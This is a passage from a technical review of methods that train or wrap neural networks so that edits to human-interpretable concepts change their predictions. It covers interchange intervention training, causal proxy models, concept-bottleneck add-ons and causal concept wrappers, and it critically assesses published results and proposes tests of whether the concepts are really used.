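Models that read text letter by letter still did better than models trained with IIT on tasks that involve only letters. One of them, ByT5, reversed 99% of strings with new word pieces. IIT did best among the small models when the task also involved meaning and context. On spelling corrections that depend on the rest of the sentence, it raised accuracy from 36.6% to 46.6%. The best small model without IIT reached 45.3%, and GPT-3, which is far larger, reached 78.4%.

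### When the causal model is only approximate

In medicine, an exactly correct causal model is rarely available. Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, applied IIT to type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that the US drug regulator has accepted as a substitute for some preclinical trials. The simulator's equations describe 13 quantities, including sugar in the stomach and insulin in the blood. The network has one module per quantity, and the connections between modules follow the equations. Some equations form feedback loops, which a network that runs straight from input to output can't reproduce, so the researchers deleted the terms that create them.

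The network predicts blood glucose at a set time after breakfast. It was trained on data from 200 simulated patients, including 40 for validation, and tested on 30 others. The table gives its root mean squared error over ten runs.

| Minutes after breakfast | Ordinary training (mg/dL) | IIT (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17.4 | 16.0 |
| 45 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| 60 | 31.3 | 29.8 |
| 120 | 26.5 | 25.4 |

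The gains are between 0.5 and 1.6 mg/dL, while glucose levels in people with diabetes typically range from 40 to 400. Esponera and Cinà describe reductions of about 16 and 23 mg/dL at the two shortest times, but these numbers match the errors that remained after IIT. They ran no significance test, and every gain in mean squared error is smaller than its standard deviation across runs. IIT made the results more consistent, roughly halving that standard deviation at three of the four times.

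These tests also took the correct glucose values from the simplified simulator, so the causal model was again exactly right. With the full simulator, the same network still did better with IIT at every time point, but a smaller version did worse with it at 60 and 120 minutes. At 60 minutes, the best IIT network had a mean squared error of 1,340. An earlier model based on glucose physiology had achieved 509, but on only 10 of the 30 simulated patients.

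It is also unclear how much the network used the 13 quantities. For the 30-minute prediction, swapping any one of nine modules gave the same average error, 1.21. That would happen if swapping these modules hardly changed the prediction. If so, a low error is weak evidence that the network depends on them.

Esponera and Cinà warn that IIT will train a network to follow a wrong causal model as readily as a right one. If a hospital's rule for abnormal X-rays left out fractures, for instance, training would teach the network to keep its answer when a swap adds a fracture. They suggest injecting deliberate errors to measure the damage, but did not try it.

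Some methods need less from the causal model. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) looks for the directions in a transformer that carry a concept, using only a program's output after an intervention, without its variables or graph. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2021) replaces the causal model with a larger network and trains a smaller one to give the same output after matching swaps. Similarly, *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) trains part of an explanation system to match a frozen classifier while swapping a random 20% of the neurons in both. Using another network as the target removes the need for concept labels, but nobody has said what the swapped neurons represent, so a doctor couldn't use them to set "fluid" without further work.

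*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) goes further and gives the learner no causal model, so the learner has to predict the effects of new interventions from those of earlier ones. This may help discover a network's structure, but again it doesn't attach human concepts to that structure.

### Labels, locations and pairs

IIT needs the value of each variable for every source input. Programs supplied these values in the synthetic tasks, including for the 500,000 MQNLI training examples. Geiger and colleagues did not test how accuracy changes when labels are scarce, whereas Laguna and colleagues ran an experiment that reduced their labelled set to 50 examples.

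Choosing where to put the variable takes trial and error. On the digit grids, each quadrant of activations had to be directly above its digit, and layers near the output didn't work. In BERT, the first few layers gave lower accuracy than layer 6 onwards. For the letter tasks that involve meaning, Huang and colleagues recommend early layers. These findings make sense if the layers below the variable's location must be able to compute it and the layers above must be able to use it, since a letter is available almost immediately but the relation between two phrases takes several layers to compute.

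The network's connections also matter. In the glucose study, a version with 13 unconnected modules gave nearly every patient a similar prediction at 120 minutes, whichever way the researchers trained it. The number of activations given to a variable may matter too, since only the smaller connected network got worse with IIT.

For ReaSCAN, Geiger and colleagues report that the choice of location substantially affected both performance and generalisation. How they paired bases with sources also affected performance, but they left this for later research. A developer would therefore need to compare several locations and pairings on inputs that differ from the training data in the ways expected in use.

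### Effects from the rest of the network

Gupta and colleagues used IIT to train small transformers, which passed every swap in a validation set, but unaligned parts still affected their output. Networks trained with an added strictness loss, a method the researchers call strict IIT, also kept their answers when unaligned parts were swapped.

InterpBench is a set of 86 transformers, built with strict IIT, that implement known algorithms. Researchers can use them to check whether their methods for finding a network's mechanism give the right answer. For 85 of the transformers, the causal model is itself a transformer that the program Tracr compiled from code.

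Strict training makes the unaligned parts harmless only under the kinds of change it covers. Gupta and colleagues found that setting those parts' activations to an average value also had little effect, but setting them to zero changed the output. This may mean that the network relies on a constant contribution from those parts, or just that zeroing is an unreliable test. The models are also tiny, and each performs one task. The largest network the researchers describe in detail has six layers and 64 activations per word.

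### Large language models

Researchers have mostly used IIT on small networks. With larger language models, they often freeze the weights and use swaps to find where the model represents a concept, instead of training it to represent the concept in a chosen place. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studies how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, which start again after the last value, like the hours on a clock. It learns a small set of directions in the activations such that swapping along them gives the same output as an algorithm would. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) allows for more complicated representations. It learns a reversible transformation of the activations, swaps some of the transformed values between a prompt that has a feature and one that lacks it, and then reverses the transformation.

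Freezing the weights protects predictions made without edits. It also removes the need to search for a location that training can work with, because the method looks for the one the model already uses. In the two-number network, where the probe reads a and the head uses b, a search based on swaps would find b. A user could then edit b directly, without retraining.

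## Can a second network be trained to accept the edits instead?

A hospital that can't change its classifier, or doesn't want to, can leave it frozen and train a second network that accepts concept edits. This network can be a proxy, which takes the same X-ray as input and learns to predict the original's output, or a wrapper, which takes the original's activations and replaces its head with a new one that predicts through concepts. Both methods can produce a network that responds to concepts. But an edit to the second network is evidence about the original only if the two respond alike when a concept changes, and researchers have rarely checked whether they do.

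### A copy that accepts swaps

Causal proxy models, which Wu and colleagues built for restaurant reviews, start as exact copies of the black box. Let N be the frozen original, P the proxy, x a review, and x̃ a version of that review with one opinion changed, for instance about the food. The first loss covers unedited reviews:

mimic loss = CE( N(x), P(x) )

CE is a form of cross-entropy that compares all of the two networks' output probabilities, so the proxy learns how confident the original is as well as which star rating it ranks first. The second loss covers edits:

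hidden-state loss = CE( N(x̃), P(x with H ← H(s)) )

H is the group of activations reserved for the concept, and s is another training review in which the concept has its new value. This is IIT, except that the answers come from the original network instead of a causal model.

The second loss can get low only if H carries the information about the concept and the later layers read it from there. Suppose x praises the food and x̃ criticises it. If the proxy stored its information about food outside H, that information would still come from x, and the predicted rating would be too high. If H held nothing about food, the proxy would give the same output whether the new opinion was "negative" or "unknown", although the targets differ.

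In BERT, each concept has a slot of 192 activations in the tenth of twelve layers, at a position that summarises the text. The four slots fill all 768 activations at that position, so any other information the later layers use must share those slots or come from the positions of individual words. Wu and colleagues give the hidden-state loss three times the weight of the mimic loss, and train a small probe on each slot at the same time.

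They also test a simpler proxy with no swaps. It reads the review followed by a special symbol that means, for example, "food: negative", and learns to output N(x̃). A user edits a concept by adding the symbol, but the proxy has no concept representation to inspect.

### Testing the copy on rewritten reviews

The benchmark for these proxies, CEBaB, starts from 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. People rewrote them to change one opinion at a time, which brought the total to 15,089 texts, and five people labelled the concepts and star rating of each one. This allows a check that most datasets don't. We can run the original on a review and on its rewritten version, see how much its output changes, and compare that with the change the proxy predicts:

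error = distance between [ N(x̃) − N(x) ] and [ P(x with H ← H(s)) − N(x) ]

With straight-line distance, N(x) cancels, so the error is the distance between the original model's output on the rewritten review and the proxy's output after the edit.

The rewritten reviews give 19,684 training pairs. Few datasets have similar rewrites, so Wu and colleagues also made 74,574 pairs by sampling reviews whose labels differ on only one concept. Reviews paired this way can differ in many ways the labels don't cover.

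They compare the proxies with two other methods. The first, the S-Learner, is in effect a CBM fitted to the original's outputs. One network predicts the four concepts, and a logistic regression turns them into a rating. The second uses the language model GPT-3 to rewrite the review, then runs the original on the new text. The table gives the average error for two of the four black boxes, BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network.

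| Method | BERT, sampled pairs | BERT, human-written pairs | LSTM, sampled pairs | LSTM, human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3 rewrites the review | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Proxy with added symbol | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Proxy with swapped activations | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

The best earlier methods had errors of 0.74 on BERT and 0.73 on the LSTM. The S-Learner gained almost nothing from the pairs, probably because its rating depends only on four concept values.

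Human-written pairs are clearly better, but sampled pairs are more useful than the result from a single one suggests. Using the original model's output on one sampled review as the prediction gives an error of 0.81 on BERT. The proxy trained on thousands of such reviews gets 0.60, presumably because their accidental differences average out. This is encouraging for hospitals, which can look for two X-rays whose labels differ only in "fluid" but can't produce a matching X-ray of the same patient with fluid added.

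With human-written pairs, GPT-3 matched the proxies on BERT and beat them on the LSTM. Language models have improved a lot since 2022, so rewriting the input is probably now the better choice for text. It needs no second classifier, and it gives the original model's actual output on the new text. Doing the same for an X-ray would mean adding fluid to the image convincingly without changing anything else.

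Nearly all of the proxy's improvement comes from the swaps. When Wu and colleagues removed the hidden-state loss, the error on BERT rose from 0.45 to 0.79, close to the 0.80 of an untrained copy of the original. Removing the probes raised it only to 0.47. The source review also needs the right label. For RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the error rose from 0.47 to 0.72 when they picked sources at random. It was 0.44 when they picked sources by the probe's predicted label instead of the human one, so not all the stored examples a user copies from would need human labels.

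### Does the copy still predict well?

Wu and colleagues measure ordinary performance with macro-F1, which combines missed and false predictions for each star rating and averages over the five ratings. With human-written pairs, the swap-based proxies scored about as well as the originals: 0.69 against 0.70 for BERT, 0.71 against 0.70 for RoBERTa, 0.68 against 0.65 for GPT-2 and 0.59 against 0.60 for the LSTM.

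These scores compare each model with the true ratings. They don't show how often the proxy and the original agree, because two models can both score 0.70 and make different mistakes. Wu and colleagues also tested how well the edits predict the proxy's output on the rewritten review. The errors were smaller than for the original's output, at 0.37 instead of 0.47 for RoBERTa and 0.42 instead of 0.54 for the LSTM. Because the edits predict the proxy's behavior better than the original's, they suggest replacing the original with the proxy.

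Edits to one concept can also affect others. Setting the food slot to "unknown" weakened the correlation between food opinions and predicted ratings by 57.5%, as intended, but it also changed the correlations for other concepts.

### A module for an existing bottleneck

The add-on module of Hoffmann and colleagues is a much smaller second network. It needs a CBM to start with, so a hospital with an ordinary black box would first have to fit a post hoc CBM to it. The module estimates a covariance matrix Σ for the concepts' scores, which a sigmoid turns into probabilities. When a user corrects a set of concepts S, the remaining concepts R change as follows:

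new scores of R = old scores of R + Σ(R,S) · Σ(S,S)⁻¹ · (corrected scores of S − predicted scores of S)

If the user corrects only one concept, the score of each other concept changes by the size of the correction times a ratio, which is the covariance of the two concepts divided by the variance of the corrected one. Suppose this ratio is 0.5 when fluid is corrected and the other concept is an enlarged heart, and both start with a score of −1, or a probability of 0.27. If a doctor raises the fluid score by 4, the score for an enlarged heart rises by 2, to 1, and its probability rises to 0.73.

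When Hoffmann and colleagues train the module on edits, each edit corrects a random 20% of the concepts (about 22 of the 112). They compute the loss on both the concepts and the species, and average it over 20 random choices of concepts per photograph. Without edits, the frozen CBM alone identified 67.4% of the birds correctly. Adding the module raised this by about one percentage point, whichever way they trained it.

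The small benefit of training on edits, reported earlier, came from a test that corrected the most uncertain concepts first. It reverses when the test corrects concepts in random order. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.893 for the plain CBM, 0.908 with the ordinarily trained module and 0.885 with the edit-trained one. This is odd, because the edit-trained module was trained on random choices. Hoffmann and colleagues write that both versions beat the plain CBM in this test, but in their table the edit-trained version does worse.

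The edit-trained module was also more sensitive to how users set a concept's value. In training, the corrected probabilities were always close to 0 or 1. Hoffmann and colleagues also tried a milder edit, which sets a concept to a high or low value from the range of the model's own predictions. This reduced the ordinary module's score from 0.908 to 0.882 and the edit-trained module's from 0.885 to 0.780. Training on one kind of edit can therefore make a model worse at handling another, which is a problem if users don't edit the way the developer expected.

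### Wrapping a frozen network

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) added a wrapper that predicts concepts from the activations of a frozen network that plans a car's movements. They trained a new final layer to copy the planner's choices from those concepts. On their measures, the wrapped planner's driving stayed within 1% of the original's. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* gives the example of a car that announces "approaching pedestrians" when people are on a crosswalk.

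Every decision in this wrapper passes through the concepts, but the concepts on display are not always the reason for the decision. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that they are and found that it can fail badly. They also built a new wrapper, the Causal Concept Wrapper Network.

The new wrapper turns the frozen network's last hidden layer into one vector per concept. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, shows whether the concept is present, and its direction can carry details, such as how steep a climb is. The new head uses attention, so it computes the output from a weighted average of the vectors. It applies no constant offsets to the vectors, so a vector of zeros adds nothing to the average.

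Training includes the usual losses on the output and the concepts, plus four more. Let M be the full set of concept vectors, M_j the vector for concept j, h(M) the head's output, h(0) its output when every vector is zero, and y the correct output. The contribution of concept j on its own is:

d_j = h(only M_j, all others zero) − h(0)

The four additional losses are:

- Necessity: the sum, over absent concepts, of ‖h(M with M_j ← M̃_j) − h(M)‖². Here M̃_j is a vector that a separate generative model produces to show what M_j might be if the concept were present. Switching on an absent concept should not change the output.
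- Sufficiency: ‖h(0) + (sum of d_j over present concepts) − y‖². The present concepts should be enough to produce the correct output.
- Independence: ‖h(M) − h(0) − (sum of d_j over all concepts)‖². The separate contributions should add up to the total.
- Presence: the sum, over present concepts, of max(0, ‖h(M) − h(0)‖ / k − ‖d_j‖)², where k is the number of present concepts. Each should contribute at least an equal share, so that one can't do the work of all of them.

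The training labels determine which concepts count as present. This training doesn't require a causal model, as IIT does, or pairs of inputs that differ in one concept, as causal proxy models do.

However, the necessity loss conflicts with concept editing. A doctor who asks "what if there were fluid?" wants the prediction to change, and this loss trains the wrapper to keep it the same. Correcting a missed finding may not work either. If the wrapper misses fluid, its fluid vector is close to zero, and the doctor switches it on. In training, the head was given that change only on images without fluid, where the target was an unchanged prediction. Rountree and colleagues don't test corrections. They aim to make the displayed concepts the ones that drive the output, which is a different goal from making the output follow a user's edits.

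The loss can even require two different outputs for the same activations. In one experiment, the frozen network flies an aircraft that follows another. The concepts come in two pairs, "lead" or "lag" (the nose points ahead of the leading aircraft or behind it) and "climb" or "dive", and exactly one concept in each pair is present. The output should stay the same whether we start from "lead, climb" and switch on "lag", or start from "lag, climb" and switch on "lead". But when each concept is a single number that is either on or off, both edits produce the same activations, with lead, lag and climb all on, so the head can give only one output for both. Vectors avoid this problem because their directions can differ between the two cases. This may be why the four losses improved results by 8.1 percentage points on the measure described next when each concept had 16 numbers, but made no clear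 difference when it had one.

### How to measure an effect share

Rountree and colleagues score a wrapper by the share of the effect on its output that comes from concepts that are present. For an aircraft labelled "lead, climb", they measure the effects of the lead and lag vectors roughly as follows:

1. Collect test inputs labelled "lead, climb" and others labelled "lead, dive", and match inputs from similar flight conditions.
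2. Build mixed sets of concept vectors, with some from a climbing match and others from a diving match. The climb and dive vectors always switch together.
3. Run each mixed set through the head and record how far the output moves when one vector switches from its climbing version to its diving version. Average over every order in which the vectors could switch.

The effects of the climb and dive vectors come from a second comparison, between "lead, climb" and "lag, climb". Each concept's share is its effect divided by the sum of all four effects. The shares of the concepts that are present are then added.

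In these comparisons, a vector's own label stays the same while another concept changes. The lag concept is absent from both sets in step 1, so its vector shouldn't move the output. If it does, it carries information a user wouldn't expect to find there. But the lead vector could also carry information about climbing and diving, which would raise the share instead of lowering it. A high share therefore shows that absent concepts have little influence, but not that each present concept's vector carries only that concept.

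### Architecture or training?

The second driving test used CarRacing, a simple video game with three concepts: left turn, right turn and straight. The errors in the table are mean squared errors in the wrapper's actions.

| Measure | Earlier wrapper | New wrapper without the four losses | New wrapper with the four losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, effect share of present concepts | 50.0% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
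| Aircraft, error | 0.122 | 0.124 | 0.125 |
| CarRacing, effect share of present concept | 33.1% | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| CarRacing, error | 0.0015 | 0.0419 | 0.0419 |

The earlier wrapper did no better than if the effect were spread evenly across concepts, which would give present concepts half of it in the aircraft task (two of four are present at any time) and a third in CarRacing (one of three). Yet it predicted the two pairs of aircraft concepts with 91% and 98% accuracy. A wrapper can therefore display concepts accurately even if its head does not distinguish present concepts from absent ones.

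Most of the improvement comes from the new architecture. On the aircraft task, it raised the share by 38 percentage points, and the four losses added another 6. In CarRacing, the losses added 2 points, which is within the noise. When Rountree and colleagues applied the losses to the earlier wrapper's architecture, its share on the aircraft task rose only from 50.0% to 51.7%, while its error almost doubled, to 0.233.

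In CarRacing, the new wrapper's error is 28 times that of the earlier one, though Rountree and colleagues report that both wrappers completed the task when they watched them drive. The new wrapper had one number per concept in this test. With 16 numbers per concept and a wider encoder, its error fell to 0.0025, but its effect share also fell, to 75.3% with the losses and 63.5% without them. So the losses matter more when the vectors have room for extra information, and a developer may have to choose between accurate actions and a high effect share.

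On the CUB bird photographs, neither the new wrapper nor the CBM used the four losses in training. Concepts present in the photograph accounted for 91.3% of the effect in the wrapper and 41.6% in the CBM. These numbers aren't comparable with the others, because Rountree and colleagues measured the effect by setting each concept to "absent" in turn. Only about 7 of the 112 concepts are present in a typical photograph, so they would account for about 6% of the effect if it were spread evenly across concepts, and the CBM's 41.6% is well above that. The frozen network had already trained on about 80% of the test photographs, which makes the wrapper's 99.6% concept accuracy hard to interpret.

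One test shows that the architecture alone is not enough. Rountree and colleagues added a meaningless placebo concept to the aircraft task. Without the four losses, the placebo accounted for 98.2% of the effect and the real concepts that were present accounted for 0.9%. With the losses, the placebo's share fell to 28.2%, which is a large improvement but still a substantial share. The wrapper's task error was hardly affected, so nobody would have noticed the problem from how it flew.

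### Wrong labels

Label errors cause similar damage. When 10% of the aircraft labels were wrong, the present concepts' share dropped from 97.3% to 71.6%, while the accuracy of the lead and lag predictions fell only from 96.4% to 96.2%. These figures come from a version with a wider encoder, so the share starts above 94.5%. In CarRacing, the share fell from 75.3% to 61.8%.

The four losses rely on the labels to decide which concepts should have no effect, so wrong labels should do some damage. But these losses can't be the main cause, because a wrapper trained without them lost even more, falling from 88.1% to 59.6%. The concept loss is a likelier cause. It trains each vector's length to match its label, so if one label in ten is wrong, the best length for a clearly absent concept is about 0.1 instead of 0. Because the vector is no longer zero, its direction can carry information to the head.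 The task error fell slightly with noisy labels, which fits this explanation.

Missing labels did much less harm than wrong ones. The share was still 93.3% when only 10% of the aircraft data had concept labels. This suggests that a few thousand carefully checked labels might be more useful than many automatic ones for the X-ray datasets, where software extracted the concepts from written reports.

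### Explaining the original or replacing it

A second network can explain the original only if it learns from the original's outputs, as it does with the mimic loss and some other methods. *DiConStruct* trains a model to approximate any black box while describing causal relations between concepts. *Intervening in Black Box* fits a CBM to the original's outputs on the classes the original tends to confuse, then removes concepts that contribute to wrong answers. The new wrapper for bird photographs, by contrast, learns from the true species. Its target is the right answer even when the frozen network gets a bird wrong, so it is a new classifier built on the frozen network's activations. Rountree and colleagues say that the effects they measure belong to the wrapper.

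Two networks can agree on every unedited X-ray and still respond differently when a concept changes, so agreement on ordinary inputs isn't enough either. Of the methods above, only causal proxy models have been tested against the original network's behavior on rewritten inputs, and even their lowest errors were well above zero. Until someone runs a similar test on a wrapper, its response to an edit is evidence only about the wrapper, not the original network.

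A proxy could pass that test perfectly and still compute its predictions differently from the original. In the two-number network, the original head, sigmoid(3b), doesn't use a. Suppose a proxy's head is sigmoid(3a), and that both activations are −1 for an X-ray without the concept and 1 for an X-ray with it. The original's prediction is then 0.05 without the concept and 0.95 with it. If a user gives the proxy an X-ray without the concept and sets a to 1, the proxy's prediction also rises from 0.05 to 0.95. This correctly predicts the original's output for an X-ray with the concept, but wrongly suggests that the original uses a.

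A proxy that imitates the original network faithfully may not help a doctor correct a mistake. If the original's output doesn't depend on fluid, an accurate proxy's won't either, and her edit will again do nothing. A developer could fix this by replacing N(x̃) in the hidden-state loss with the correct answer for x̃. The proxy would then learn to respond to fluid correctly, but it would no longer be a guide to the original, and the hospital would have to validate it as a new classifier.

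## After such training, does the probe show what the network uses?

A hospital that installs a tuned network will probably display the probe's output beside each prediction. A doctor who reads "fluid: 80%" next to "abnormal" will then assume that the fluid is a reason for the answer. Whether she is right depends on three separate claims:

1. The probe reads the concept accurately from the activations.
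2. The tuned network uses what the probe reads.
3. The original network used it too.

Fine-tuning for intervenability leaves the first claim as it was, tries to make the second one true, and provides no evidence for the third.

### Each claim needs its own evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about a network's internals into three levels. Claims at the lowest level are that one thing correlates with another, at the next that changing one thing changes another, and at the highest that a change would have altered the outcome in one particular case. Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. Probe accuracy is evidence of correlation, so it can support the first claim but not the other two, which are about the effects of changes in two different networks.

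Tuning only the head can't affect the first claim, because the probe and the activations stay fixed. On the Boston X-rays, Laguna and colleagues report an average concept AUROC of 0.743 before tuning and 0.744 after. The small difference presumably comes from refitting, since they measured concept accuracy with a separate logistic regression, not with the probe a doctor would use to make edits.

The main evidence for the second claim is that edits improve the tuned network's predictions. Laguna and colleagues expect tuning to reinforce the network's reliance on the concepts, and the results fit that expectation. But these results come from edited activations, while a doctor reading the display is usually looking at an unedited prediction.

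The third claim needs tests on the original head. A hospital that wants to know why its old classifier missed a patient last year can't find out from how the tuned network responds to edits. On the animal photographs, edits already helped before tuning, which is some evidence that the original network used what the probe reads. On the X-rays, edits didn't help before tuning, but a failed edit doesn't prove that the original network ignored the concept. In the two-number network, the original head used the concept through b, while the probe reads a.

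A doctor may also ask a counterfactual question, such as whether the network's prediction for this patient would have been different without the fluid. We can edit the activations to remove the fluid and see what the network predicts. But an X-ray of the same patient without fluid might also change many other activations, so the edit may give a different prediction than that X-ray would.

### Could the head have learned to recognise an edit?

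A tuned head could respond correctly to every edit in its training data and still ignore the probe's concept on ordinary inputs. The two-number network shows how. Suppose that a and b rarely differ by more than 1 on natural inputs, and that tuning produces this head:

sigmoid( 3b + 6 · max(0, a − b − 1) − 6 · max(0, b − a − 1) )

As long as a and b are within 1 of each other, both max terms are zero and the head is the same as the original, sigmoid(3b). It uses a only when an edit has made the two activations differ by more than 1. The table compares this edit-detecting head with the original and with the tuned head from the earlier example. The concept is present in every row, so the correct answer is 1.

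| Activations (a, b) | Original head | Tuned head, sigmoid(3a + b) | Edit-detecting head |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, −0.5), no edit | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| (1, −0.5), full edit | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| (0.3, −0.5), small edit | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| (−0.5, 1), full edit through a probe that reads b | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The edit-detecting head does very well on the usual measures, because it responds to full edits and its ordinary predictions are as good as the original's. But the probe can still mislead people about what the head uses. On an unedited input with a = 0.4 and b = −0.5, the probe would suggest that the concept is present, while the head predicts 0.18 from b alone.

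Grant and colleagues give an example of an edit that works by activating a pathway that no natural input activates. Their small network adds up three hidden units and outputs A if the sum is positive. Natural A inputs activate either the first unit or the second, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between A and B activations changes the output to A for both kinds of B input, but for one kind it does so only by activating the third unit. In an extended version of the network, the same edit can also change the output to a third class, C, in contexts where C would not normally appear. A test without those contexts would not detect the problem.

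Fine-tuning for intervenability may push edited activations outside the normal range, because it uses λ = 0.8, twice the value at which many edited activations in the synthetic data had already left that range. Laguna and colleagues say that λ should be chosen with this in mind if edited activations need to stay plausible. The largest departures may not appear in their plots, which show only two of 256 directions of variation, because a linear probe can put large weights on directions in which natural activations hardly vary.

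The X-ray results are evidence that the tuned head doesn't depend entirely on unnatural activations. Such a head would have done badly on unedited X-rays, but this one's predictions on them improved, even though it received only edited activations during tuning. However, tuning starts from the original weights, so the head could keep its old way of handling ordinary inputs and add a separate response to edits.

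### True concept values can give away the answer

A head can also improve its predictions after edits by treating the concepts as a code for the correct answer. This is easiest in AwA2 and CUB, where all pictures of a species have the same concept labels. In principle, six well-chosen yes/no answers are enough to tell AwA2's 50 species apart, and eight are enough for CUB's 200. Each training edit gives the head the true values of about 42 of AwA2's 85 concepts, or 56 of CUB's 112. The head could therefore learn which combination belongs to which species without using "walks" or "fierce" as a description of the animal in the picture.

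If the probe outputs "walks" for a sitting bear, it is probably basing the label on signs of the species. The answer counts as correct, but it is weak evidence that the activations represent walking.

The X-ray labels avoid this problem because they vary from patient to patient. But 12 of the 13 concepts (all except support devices, such as tubes) are abnormalities, so the presence of any one of them probably determines the answer. A target that the concepts help predict but don't define, such as whether the patient will need intensive care, would make the test stronger.

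A network can legitimately benefit from information that a user provides. The doctor edits "fluid" because she has seen something the network missed, and a network that ignored her edit would be less useful. A CBM gains from corrections in the same way. If the aim is a better prediction after a correct edit, it may not matter much whether the head treats the concept as a description or a code. It matters if the doctor also wants to know why the network gave its first answer, or if she edits a single concept whose value doesn't reveal the target.

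### Tests that could settle the question

Several inexpensive tests could help to separate these explanations:

- Enter wrong values. If the head uses the concept, setting "fluid" to a false value should push the prediction in the direction that value implies. If the prediction hardly moves, the head probably isn't using it. The edit-detecting head would pass, because a large wrong edit also separates a from b.
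- Replace the concepts with meaningless ones. For animal photographs, give each species a random list of yes/no labels, then train the probe and tune the head as before. If edits to these labels improve predictions as much as edits to the real concepts, the gain comes from identifying the species. For X-rays, shuffling the labels between patients should remove the benefit of edits altogether, and any remaining improvement would come from retraining the head.
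- Edit through a freshly trained probe. The new probe needs different images or a different training method, since otherwise it may find nearly the same direction. In the last row of the table, a probe that reads b works perfectly with the original head but poorly with the tuned one. That would be a sign that tuning had taught the head to follow one probe's direction and not the concept in general.
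- Make smaller edits, for instance at λ = 0.2, that stay mostly within the normal range. A head that uses the concept on ordinary inputs should still respond, though less strongly. The edit-detecting head wouldn't.
- Edit a concept that has nothing to do with the target. The prediction should stay about the same. If it changes as much as it does for relevant concepts, the head may be reacting to the disturbance itself. It is also worth checking whether an edit to "fluid" changes a separate probe's reading of "fracture", or of something missing from the concept list, such as age.

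A different way of making the edit would be informative too. For a linear probe with weight vector w, we could copy the component along w from another patient's activations s:

z′ = z + [ w · (s − z) / (w · w) ] · w

After this edit, the probe gives exactly the score it gave for the other patient, so that score came from a real X-ray. The edit has no λ to choose and changes only the component along w. If the tuned head responds to edits from the search used in training but not to this one, it has learned something specific to the search.

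Laguna and colleagues' experiments cover only a small part of this list. They edited a grizzly bear into a polar bear, but did not test wrong values systematically. Their comparison of λ values used untuned networks. When they tuned networks with cosine distance, they also used it for the test edits, so each tuned head was tested only on the kind of edit it had been trained on. They report no test of tuned networks with shuffled labels or a fresh probe. The second probe they fitted to measure concept accuracy could be used for the fresh-probe test without further training.

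### Right and wrong edits in bottleneck models

Researchers have tested wrong values more thoroughly in bottleneck models. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, compared three models on birds, animals and celebrity faces. The first was a standard CBM, and the second was a concept embedding model, whose concept vectors can carry extra information. The third was a CBM with an additional training loss that sorts the image filters in one layer into 16 groups and encourages filters in the same group to respond alike. The aim is for each concept to depend on one coherent group of filters instead of scattered ones.

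Huang and colleagues replaced more and more predicted concepts with their true values, then repeated the test with wrong values. On the bird dataset, correct edits helped the CBM with the extra loss almost as much as they helped the standard CBM, and helped the embedding model less. When every concept was set to a wrong value, the CBM with the extra loss lost more accuracy than the embedding model. Results on the other two datasets were similar. Huang and colleagues suggest that the embedding model has more ways for information to bypass the concepts, so its predictions change less when the concepts are edited, whether the new values are right or wrong.

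The comparison of wrong edits is fairly convincing, because the two models started with almost the same accuracy on the birds (0.687 and 0.688). The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that well-organised filters make a model more responsive. On the faces, the standard CBM had the worst score for filter organisation, yet correct edits helped it at least as much as they helped the other models. It also started with slightly lower accuracy, which left it more room to improve. Each curve comes from a single training run.

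A tuned black box can bypass the concepts in even more ways than an embedding model can, because its head receives every activation. Wrong edits would therefore be a useful test of whether the head uses the concepts. In the two-number network, if a and b are both 1 and a user wrongly sets a to −1, the tuned head's prediction falls from 0.98 to 0.12. This proves that the head uses a, but it also means that one mistaken edit can overturn a prediction that b alone would have got right.

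Huang and colleagues also show that a small drop in average concept accuracy can accompany a large drop in prediction accuracy, even in a network whose head receives only concepts. When they hid the background of the bird photographs, the standard CBM's concept accuracy fell from 0.908 to 0.853, while its species accuracy fell from 0.653 to 0.360. Across 112 concepts, the 0.055 drop in concept accuracy means about six more mistakes per photograph.

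### Pulling edited activations towards natural ones

If unnatural activations are part of the problem, one response is to penalise them. Grant and colleagues do this with the counterfactual latent loss, which Grant introduced in earlier work in 2025. They apply it to a method that learns a linear map of a network's activations, swaps some of the mapped values between two inputs, and reverses the map. The network's weights stay frozen.

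Suppose a swap should produce activations for "fluid, no fracture". The researchers collect natural activations from inputs that really have those values and average them. If h′ is the result of the swap and h* is this average, the loss is:

½ · ‖h′ − h*‖² − ½ · cos(h′, h*)

The loss has one term that penalises distance from the average and another that rewards pointing in the same direction. Training adds this loss, with a small weight, to the usual loss for making the swap produce the right output.

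In a Llama-based language model with 7 billion parameters, small weights brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. The researchers measured closeness with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one cloud have to move to match another.

They then tried a version that applies the loss only to the directions that carry the variables and drops the output requirement. They tested it on a small network with ten classes arranged on a grid. The earth mover's distance was 0.007, compared with 0.032 when they trained the map on outputs alone, and both versions passed more than 99% of swaps. The new version also did better when they learned the map on one cluster of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 measurements, the distance during training explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the other cluster.

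This is encouraging, but the evidence for better transfer comes only from a very simple task. Grant and colleagues stress that an edit that departs less from natural activations may still use hidden routes. Liu and Chen likewise found that edits through planted routes could stay close to natural activations. The loss also doesn't distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones.

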